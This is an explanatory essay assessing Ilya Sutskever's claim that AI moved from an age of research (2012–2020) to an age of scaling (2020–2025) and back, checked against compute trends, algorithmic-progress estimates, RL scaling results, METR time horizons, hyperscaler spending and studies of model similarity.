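# Sutskever's division of AI progress into ages of research and scaling

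## What Sutskever claimed and the background to it

The computer scientist Ilya Sutskever divided the recent history of artificial intelligence (AI) into ages of research, when progress comes mainly from trying new ideas, and an age of scaling, when it comes mainly from enlarging a method that already works. He set out the division in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, and said that AI was returning to research after about five years of scaling.

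Sutskever co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. He also co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He now leads Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which he co-founded that year to build a safe AI more capable than people.

### Pre-training and scaling laws

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed these to the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, and developers hardly have to select it, because pre-training works best with all the text they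 can get.

The usual measure of error, which researchers call loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that this error falls along a smooth curve as compute (the amount of calculation) grows:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the error, C is the compute spent on training and C₀ is a fitted constant. The curve holds if model size and data grow along with compute, so that neither limits the other. With 100 times the compute, the error is multiplied by 100^−0.05, or about 0.79, so it falls by roughly a fifth. An error of 3.0 would fall to about 2.4, and the probability the model typically gives the right next token would rise from about 5% to about 9%. Halving the error takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute.

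A model's error does not directly measure its ability, though. In their first interview, in 2023, Patel asked Sutskever how seriously he took the scaling laws. Sutskever answered that they describe next-word prediction, and that connecting this to reasoning is "a whole separate challenge". He believed the two were linked but called the link complicated. It is complicated because a gain in accuracy can greatly improve performance on a task or leave it unchanged. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% on a 100-step task nearly triples the share of attempts completed without a mistake, from about 13% to about 37%. A model may also lower its average error by predicting boilerplate better, without improving at any task that users care about. The formula therefore cannot settle how much 100 times more compute would improve a model's abilities.

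More compute also calls for more text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with more compute has to decide how to split it between the two. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of it into a larger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so using a hundred times the compute means using ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

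"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that a model's parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this rule, a model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute needs ten times the data, or 14 trillion tokens, and a further factor of 100 raises that to 140 trillion. Companies can't order ten times more human writing the way they can order more chips.

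### RL training

After pre-training, laboratories turn to reinforcement learning (RL), which Sutskever described to Patel in 2025. The developers give the model a problem, and it takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions or steps of thought to produce a solution, which a grader scores. The training program then uses that one score to adjust every step, so on a long task the model learns nothing until the end. According to Sutskever, this is at least ostensibly how OpenAI trained o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, two early "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026), an investor in SSI, credits Sutskever with spearheading the research that led to o1.

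The procedure extracts little information from each attempt. An attempt of 100,000 tokens may end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit, whereas pre-training on the same amount of text gives a separate correction for each token.

Sutskever expects value functions to help. A value function estimates partway through an attempt whether it is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows that a recent move was bad without finishing the game. If a model spends a thousand steps on an approach and finds it hopeless, a value function can immediately penalise the choice that led there. But he thinks developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly.

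### The three periods

Sutskever introduced his history as "a perspective that I think might be true". In his account, people in machine learning used to tinker and look for interesting results. Scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, then gave companies a recipe they could scale up at low risk. He thinks the word "scaling" itself contributed to the shift, because it made clear what to do. He dated the age of research from 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, "maybe plus or minus, let's add error bars to those years". After that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He did not say how wide the error bars were or how long the new age would last.

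Sutskever's first reason was that data is limited. "The data is very clearly finite," he told Patel, so pre-training will eventually run out of it. Laboratories must then find a different recipe for pre-training, turn to RL, or try something else. Hoffmann's rule supports this argument but not any particular date for running out. That date depends on how much usable text exists and how far repeated or machine-written text can replace new writing. Sutskever estimated neither, and he conceded that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training.

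RL was the obvious next thing to expand, but Sutskever doubted that it was a good use of compute. He said laboratories were by then using more compute on it than on pre-training, though his source was "what people say on Twitter". Long attempts take a lot of compute to produce, and each yields "a relatively small amount of learning". He would not even call this scaling, and he wanted to know whether someone could find a more productive way to use the same compute. The low yield is real, but an inefficient method can still be worth using if the skills it produces are valuable enough. A better method would be valuable, but his argument doesn't establish how far the existing one can go.

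Sutskever said that 100 times the scale would make things different "for sure", but he did not believe it would transform everything. This is a judgement that the scaling law neither supports nor refutes, because a fifth less error could mean a minor improvement or a dramatic one. It is also the hardest part of his case to test, because he did not say what would count as a transformation. He has a stake in the question, since SSI has less compute than the largest laboratories and its prospects are better if new ideas can beat more compute.

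### What research would have to find

Sutskever most wants research to explain why models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalization is how well a learner copes with situations unlike those it trained on. In late 2025 he cited as evidence that models scored very well on hard tests, yet when a user asked one to fix a bug, it might introduce a second bug, then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second.

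Sutskever suspected that developers were designing RL tasks with the public tests in mind. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Both he and Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models were like the first, but even more so. Patel wondered whether pre-training was itself a kind of 10,000 hours of practice, obtained for free. Sutskever did not answer this directly, but said it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pre-training data.

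His deeper argument started from how little experience people need to learn something. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever granted that evolution probably equipped people in advance for seeing and moving, which would help explain this. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period", and that there is some principle of learning for researchers to find.

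This is persuasive as a proof that a better learner can exist, but it is weak evidence about how to build one. It also doesn't rule out that generalization improves as models grow and their training becomes more varied, in which case enlarging current methods might close the gap without any new principle. Excluding that possibility would call for measurements of the gap across several generations of models, and Sutskever offered none. He did raise the difficulty that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning less computationally efficient than it looks. He said he had many opinions about the solution but that circumstances kept him from discussing them.

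Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. Sutskever said 5 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2045 counting from 2025. He pictures "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows rather little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. A model would not fit that description if it did many jobs well only because its developers had trained it for each one.

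### His earlier statements

In 2014, at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, Sutskever presented sequence-to-sequence learning, in which one neural network reads a sentence and another writes its translation. He concluded that a big enough dataset and a very big neural network guarantee success. He expressed this faith in scale in the early years of what he would later call the age of research.

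The 2023 interview has a chapter headed "New ideas are overrated", but Sutskever did not say those words. He told Patel that coming up with whole new ideas is "a modest part of the work" and that understanding results and existing ideas matters more, though he granted that new ideas also take a lot of time. When Patel asked about his work on ImageNet, the image collection AlexNet became known for classifying, he called it "a new understanding of very old things".

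Sutskever had already made much of his 2025 argument in that earlier conversation. He said that the data would run out at some point, although the situation was "still quite good". He expected the existing paradigm to go "really, really far" but thought it quite likely that general AI would eventually take a different form. He denied that hardware was holding back any idea he wanted to try. Between 2023 and 2025, he mostly changed his view of how near the shift from scaling to research was.

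In November 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued, according to *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* by CFG, a European think tank. Prominent sceptics took this and similar leaks from other laboratories as a sign that deep learning was hitting a wall. CFG objected that pre-training is only one part of how companies develop a model. What Sutskever told Reuters is consistent with that objection, since he also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

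A month later he returned to NeurIPS to accept an award for the sequence-to-sequence paper, published ten years earlier. He told the audience that pre-training as they knew it would end. He said that compute keeps growing through better chips and larger clusters but data does not, because "we have but one internet", and he compared data to a fossil fuel. The possible successors he listed included AI agents, synthetic data and using more compute at inference, when a trained model is answering.

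Sutskever labeled the 2010s differently in 2024 and 2025. He told Reuters in 2024 that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an "age of wonder and discovery". In 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was the age of research. Shifting the dates by a year or two does not resolve the conflict, because the two accounts give opposite names to the same decade. He may have misspoken to Reuters and meant the 2020s, or he may have been thinking of his own work in the 2010s, much of which consisted of making networks bigger. Either way, his account is more consistent about the turn he places in the mid-2020s than about what came before it, so his names for the earlier periods deserve less weight.

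### "Scaling is over"

Headlines and summaries overstated the claim. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) at first reported his view that more compute and data "no longer guarantees progress". He had told Patel that current work "will go some distance and then peter out", but in the next sentence he said it would continue to improve without becoming what he is looking for. Those two statements are in tension. When Patel later suggested a future where the other companies' approach "stalls out", Sutskever went along with the term, saying the companies would look very similar and earn enormous revenue, though perhaps not profits.

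Sutskever corrected this on X within days. According to an update The Decoder added on 28 November 2025, he now said that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder called this walking back his comments, which is fair for the word "stall" but less so for the rest, since he had already predicted continued improvement in the interview.

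The corrected thesis is about what current methods will lack. It would count against the thesis if laboratories scaled up those methods and got a system that learned unfamiliar skills from as little experience as a person needs, but rising test scores do not count against it.

Sutskever told Patel that much more compute helps anyone who wants to build the best system, and he has never said that scale stopped mattering. He questioned whether a researcher needs the largest machines to show that an idea works. In July 2026, when SSI gained access to a new generation of chips, he said in NVIDIA's announcement that "we have research that is worthy of scaling up".

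Outsiders cannot yet judge that research. SSI had released no notable model or paper by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that an investor had said a first model was days away. It also reported speculation that the model could update its own parameters while reading a document. That ability would be a step towards the learner Sutskever describes, but he kept silent, and no report of a launch had appeared by early December.

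## Whether the dates fit the record of AI progress

Sutskever puts one boundary at 2020 and another at 2025. Training runs did not start growing faster around 2020, as they should have if developers began the age of scaling by using much more compute.

### Compute before and after 2020

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Moore's law, under which chips roughly double in power every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase. This growth took place during what Sutskever calls the age of research. He almost certainly knew about it, because he co-wrote a 2019 addendum to the analysis, which found that compute had doubled only about every two years before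 2012.

OpenAI's rate is probably too steep for the field as a whole. The company plotted only 15 systems, and it picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, according to the caption in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems. Among ordinary models, compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, compared with every 21.3 months before that. A group of much larger models appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. These used roughly 100 times as much compute as ordinary models, and their compute then doubled about every ten months. The researchers reported no change of pace around 2020 in either group, though they separated the groups by intuition and were not confident in the split.

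Their data end in early 2022, too early to show much about the age of scaling. Epoch AI, a research group that Sevilla co-founded, extended the record in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024). The 4-5x rate covers the whole period from 2010 to May 2024.

The only anomaly near the boundary between the two ages counts against Sutskever's dates. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's rate would have given about ten doublings. GPT-3, which Sutskever credits with helping to start the age of scaling, took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from three years earlier.

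| Estimate | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | Largest runs | 3.4 months | about 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Ordinary milestone models | 5.7 months | about 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | late 2015–2022 | Very large models | 9.9 months | about 2.3 times |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2021 | Largest runs | over 3 years | under 1.3 times |
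| Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | Notable and frontier models | 5–6 months | 4–5 times |

The best defence of the 2020 boundary is that from then on developers could forecast what more compute would achieve. AlphaGo Zero's compute produced a superhuman Go player, and ten times as much would only have produced a better one. GPT-3, by contrast, could attempt many different tasks after seeing a few examples. Kaplan's scaling law let a company estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it.

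The scaling results of 2020 were not entirely new. The largest models in the early years of deep learning classified images, and Lohn and Musser write in *AI and Compute* (2022) that researchers in that field quickly realised that more computing power reliably helped. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, with fitted curves for translation, speech, images and text. The 2020 results added a predictable curve for a single general-purpose model. This is a real boundary in what developers knew, but nobody could find it from the compute record alone.

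### Research during the age of scaling

An age of scaling could still contain a lot of research. The usual measure of this is algorithmic progress, which is how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance a year later.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered more than 200 results that language models had achieved between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for time, so that a given amount of compute goes further in later years. The compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. One can express this as "effective compute":

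E = C × 2^(m/8)

C is the compute a developer actually uses, and m is the number of months since the starting date. Over the five years from 2020 to 2025, better methods would multiply effective compute by 2^7.5, or about 180. Growth in actual compute of four to five times a year would multiply it by a further 1,000 to 3,000. Better methods would therefore account for about two-fifths of the doublings in effective compute.

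The same calculation for 2012 to 2020 gives much the same split. The similarity is partly an artefact of Ho's main model, which fits a single rate of algorithmic progress to the whole period and so could not show a change between ages. But Ho and colleagues also concluded that added compute had contributed more than better methods over the period they studied, most of which falls in Sutskever's age of research.

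Error in predicting text misses much of what developers have improved since 2023, including RL. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) uses test scores instead. Models rarely take all the same tests, so the method gives each model a single ability score and each test a difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best fit the known results. Scores on a few tests are enough to place a model on that scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. By comparing models of equal ability from different dates, the paper estimates that newer methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, methods would account for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute from 2020 to 2025.

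The two estimates measure different things, so they do not conflict, but whether scale or research contributed more depends on which one is used. Neither isolates the contribution of ideas very cleanly, because both attribute to "algorithms" any progress that compute does not explain, including gains from cleaner data, and because many methods save more compute in larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Still, on either estimate, a company that had only scaled up its 2020 methods would have fallen far behind by 2025.

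### Whether scaling stopped in 2025

Google released Gemini 3 a week before Sutskever's interview appeared. Oriol Vinyals, who wrote the sequence-to-sequence paper with Sutskever and now helps lead Gemini, posted that the pre-training gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". His account conflicts with the view that pre-training had plateaued. But he credited improved pre-training, which could mean a larger run, better methods or both.

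Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was more explicit about a later model, Gemini 4 Argon. In October 2026 it credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). It did not say how much each had contributed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also still believed in scaling. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks.

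In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, and code from one company is a narrow test. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that broader measures of capability did not accelerate to the same degree. Still, Sutskever expected pre-training to run short of data, and at OpenAI it improved faster in 2026 than in any earlier year on record.

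The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that involves both scale and research. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then enlarged its runs in steps with compute it had not been able to use. gw presents this as the default explanation to beat and does not claim to have proved it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise described GPT-5.5 as the culmination of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. If gw is right, OpenAI resumed scaling pre-training in the first year of Sutskever's new age of research.

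### The case for a turn to methods

The strongest testimony on the other side comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, for whom the Kaplan scaling laws are named. In December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

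The largest models in Sevilla and colleagues' data, which end in early 2022, took about 8 × 10^23 operations to train. Four more years of growth by a factor of four to five a year would put the largest runs of 2026 between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations. Most Claude models therefore used less than half the compute that the trend predicts for the largest runs, yet some were among the best available.

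However, "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. The smaller runs were still not small by 2020 standards, since 10^26 operations is about 300 times what GPT-3 took. Anthropic may also be unusual. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

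Models with similar pre-training but very different abilities provide cleaner evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports two more comparisons on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, and GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

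Independent scores follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the first GPT-4o at 128, GPT-4.5 at 137 and o3 at 147. Only 7 points separate GPT-3.5 from the first GPT-4. These gaps show that much of the progress came from something other than pre-training. They do not show that ideas mattered more than compute, because RL also uses compute, and reasoning models use still more when they answer.

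Kaplan's claim also supports Sutskever's date less than it first seems to. If algorithmic progress dominated for several years before December 2026, then it already accounted for much of the progress during the age of scaling. That is evidence against calling those years an age of scaling, and it leaves 2025 with no particular importance. Kaplan's claim is also compatible with Amodei's view, because gains from compute can be predictable while researchers keep improving the method that uses it.

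### Time horizons and the speed of progress

If 2025 was a turning point, one might expect the pace of progress to change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures that pace by the models' time horizons. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. That is about tenfold growth a year, up from a little over threefold. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

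The exact rate is uncertain. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The acceleration also appears to have started before 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and it dated a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons to October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

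Time horizons measure only what a finished model can do, so they cannot show why it improved. A developer can lengthen the horizon with a larger pre-training run, more RL, a better method or more compute at inference, and developers changed all of these over the same period. Separating their effects would require compute figures for each stage of each model, which laboratories usually keep secret.

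Several rival explanations fit the curve. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a large share of compute. On that view, progress was fast because labs were scaling up RL from a small base, which they cannot do for long. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, though the forecast extends for another year.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at laboratories separately. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company sped up only once. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes were the effect of large-scale RL, which reached Anthropic later. If so, any single date for the whole industry partly reflects which company happened to be ahead.

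AI may also be speeding up the research itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) credits AI labour with roughly doubling the pace and treats the gains from RL as a separate cause. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research.

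### Whether growth in RL is scaling

The 2025 boundary depends heavily on a definition. Sutskever would not call the growth of RL scaling, because each long attempt teaches the model so little. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that it can nevertheless be quite predictable. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour of work by one chip, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate as RL compute grew:

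R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1, it reaches 40% at C_mid, about 56% with ten times that compute, and nearly 60% with a hundred times. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and successfully predicted the results of continuing the run to 100,000 GPU-hours.

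Many design choices changed only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but some training methods had higher ceilings than others. Once a method is close to its ceiling, more compute adds almost nothing, and a developer who wants further gains has to do research to find a better method. The experiments measured success on unseen problems of the same kind as those in training, so they do not address Sutskever's complaint about generalization.

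Even so, it is hard to see why low efficiency should stop Sutskever from calling RL scaling when he applies the word to pre-training, the original recipe, whose returns under the scaling law are also very poor. RL counts as scaling if the test is whether enlarging a known method brings predictable gains, at least until a given method nears its ceiling.

If RL counts as scaling, the age of scaling had not ended by December 2026. If only pre-training counts, the natural end date is 2024, when reasoning models arrived and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains had plateaued, but Gemini 3 and OpenAI's 2026 models then look like a resumption after a pause at some laboratories. Such a pause doesn't necessarily mean that pre-training had stopped working, since a company with a limited number of chips will use them where they bring the most improvement, and in 2024 that was probably RL. The year 2025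 would mark a distinct change if laboratories began to use more compute on RL than on pre-training that year, but Sutskever had only heard this from others.

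## How the word "scaling" shaped investment and research

Sutskever told Patel that the word "scaling" is an example of how language affects thought. In his account, once the scaling laws and GPT-3 had shown that a recipe worked, people knew from that one word what to do next. Companies loved the recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas a company that funds research can only tell its researchers to "come up with something". So everyone started doing the same thing. Scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", he said, and left "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

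He thinks two other terms had a similar effect. People began to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), he said, in reaction to "narrow AI", the label for programs that could beat a chess champion but do nothing else. "Pre-training" then reinforced the idea of generality, because more pre-training made a model better at nearly everything at once. Together, the terms encouraged people to imagine a finished system that could already do every job. Sutskever believes this idea went too far, since by that standard a human being is not an AGI. People start with a foundation of skills and learn most of what they need as they go.

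In these examples, though, each word came into use alongside a result. "Pre-training" suggested generality because pre-trained models were more general than chess programs. Sutskever added that RL may now be undoing the term's influence, in which case a change in practice changed how people thought. Likewise, perhaps companies invested in "scaling" because larger models worked, and would have done so whatever the approach was called.

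### When the money came

Capital spending is what a company spends on buildings, chips and other assets that last for years. The table shows total capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. The figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and the 2026 figure is partly a forecast.

| Year | Capital spending | Change on previous year |
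|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

If the scaling laws and GPT-3 persuaded these companies to invest in 2020, the companies were slow to act. Their annual spending rose by about 60% between 2020 and 2023, then grew fivefold in the next three years. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at the market research firm Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that spending had ballooned since the launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. According to S&P Global (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13% of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025.

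The early growth may have had little to do with AI. These totals cover everything the companies build, and Epoch AI notes that the companies do not disclose how much goes into AI. Even in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of Amazon's capital spending went to businesses other than its cloud.

Sutskever could reply that the word affected the laboratories first. Training GPT-3 cost very little next to a hyperscaler's budget, so a laboratory could have followed the recipe for years without visibly affecting these totals. But the compute used in the largest training runs did not start growing faster around 2020 either. Both records are consistent with the recipe coming first and most of the money coming only after a product became popular.

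### Demand, returns and belief

The companies attribute the spending to customer demand. In October 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Fitzgerald also found that Amazon and Google did not mention superintelligence when they reported their results. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, likewise found strong demand for AI at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

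Executives' emphasis on customer demand is weak evidence against Sutskever, because they have good reason to talk to shareholders about customers, whatever first persuaded them to build. People who run AI laboratories are more willing to cite scaling. In January 2026, for example, Amodei said that AI gets predictably better with more compute and training tasks, though this is a belief about the technology and does not justify any particular budget. The laboratories also rent computing power from the hyperscalers, so some of what a cloud company counts as customer demand comes from laboratories that want to train larger models.

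Measured returns explain part of the spending. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* estimates that by the second quarter of 2025 generative AI was adding $50 billion a quarter to the hyperscalers' revenue. At that rate it adds $200 billion a year before costs, which is less than half of Vanguard's total for capital spending in 2025.

The gap has since widened. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five hyperscalers grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to early 2026, while the cash generated by their operations grew by about 23% a year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Together with Microsoft, whose operations still brought in more than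 it spent, they planned to spend up to $828 billion in 2026.

So the companies are investing well ahead of their returns, and they must be acting on some belief about the future. It could be a belief in scaling, but it could also be a sales forecast or a fear that a rival will beat them.

Sutskever's phrase "low-risk" describes the technology better than the business. A developer could be fairly sure that a larger model would predict text better, but nobody could be nearly as sure that customers would pay enough for it. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about the cost of AI. A poor forecast from the chip maker Intel added to the fall.

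### Separating the word from the results

One way to isolate the word's influence is to look at how people responded to it before GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In 2017, "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically", by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, showed that error fell predictably with more training data across several kinds of data. Nothing like the boom of the 2020s followed. This suggests that people had to see GPT-3 perform many tasks, and then see ChatGPT attract users, before talk of scaling could move much money. The evidence is limited because this was a single technical paper, and the word was not yet in wide use.

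In November 2024, Reuters published Sutskever's view that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. This gave companies relying on the pre-training scaling law a reason to slow down, yet the hyperscalers increased their spending by 73% in 2025. The word "scaling" may have kept driving investment after the result behind it stopped holding, which would fit Sutskever's argument, but the growing use of AI and the success of RL explain the increase at least as well.

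Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Board papers from 2020 to 2023 would show whether directors approved new data centres because of a predicted error curve or a sales forecast. Records of how laboratories divided their compute would show whether they rejected unusual proposals in favour of larger runs. The compute records would matter most, because Sutskever's complaint is mainly about research that nobody did. Without such evidence, the word's separate influence on investment is plausible but unproven, and the timing of the spending suggests that products and users were the larger cause.

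### Whether models became alike

The next step in his argument, that everyone did the same thing, is easier to examine. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 language models and reported 25 of them in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each prompt. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

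similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two answers with the same meaning score close to 1, and answers to unrelated prompts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same prompt from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

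These scores look less dramatic against a fairer comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured the similarity of such pairs when the two answers expressed different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages Jiang and colleagues found between models. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the original paper's main threshold for calling answers alike.

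Some of the effect remains, since the original paper's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also favor that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, so a model can produce a wider range of answers than its usual one suggests.

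Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. It counted only cases where both models in a pair were wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. In those cases, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13% by chance.

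Models were more likely to agree if they shared a developer or a base architecture, but on the second leaderboard each added only about seven or eight percentage points. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If models increasingly make the same mistakes as they improve, having more companies adds less variety than one would expect.

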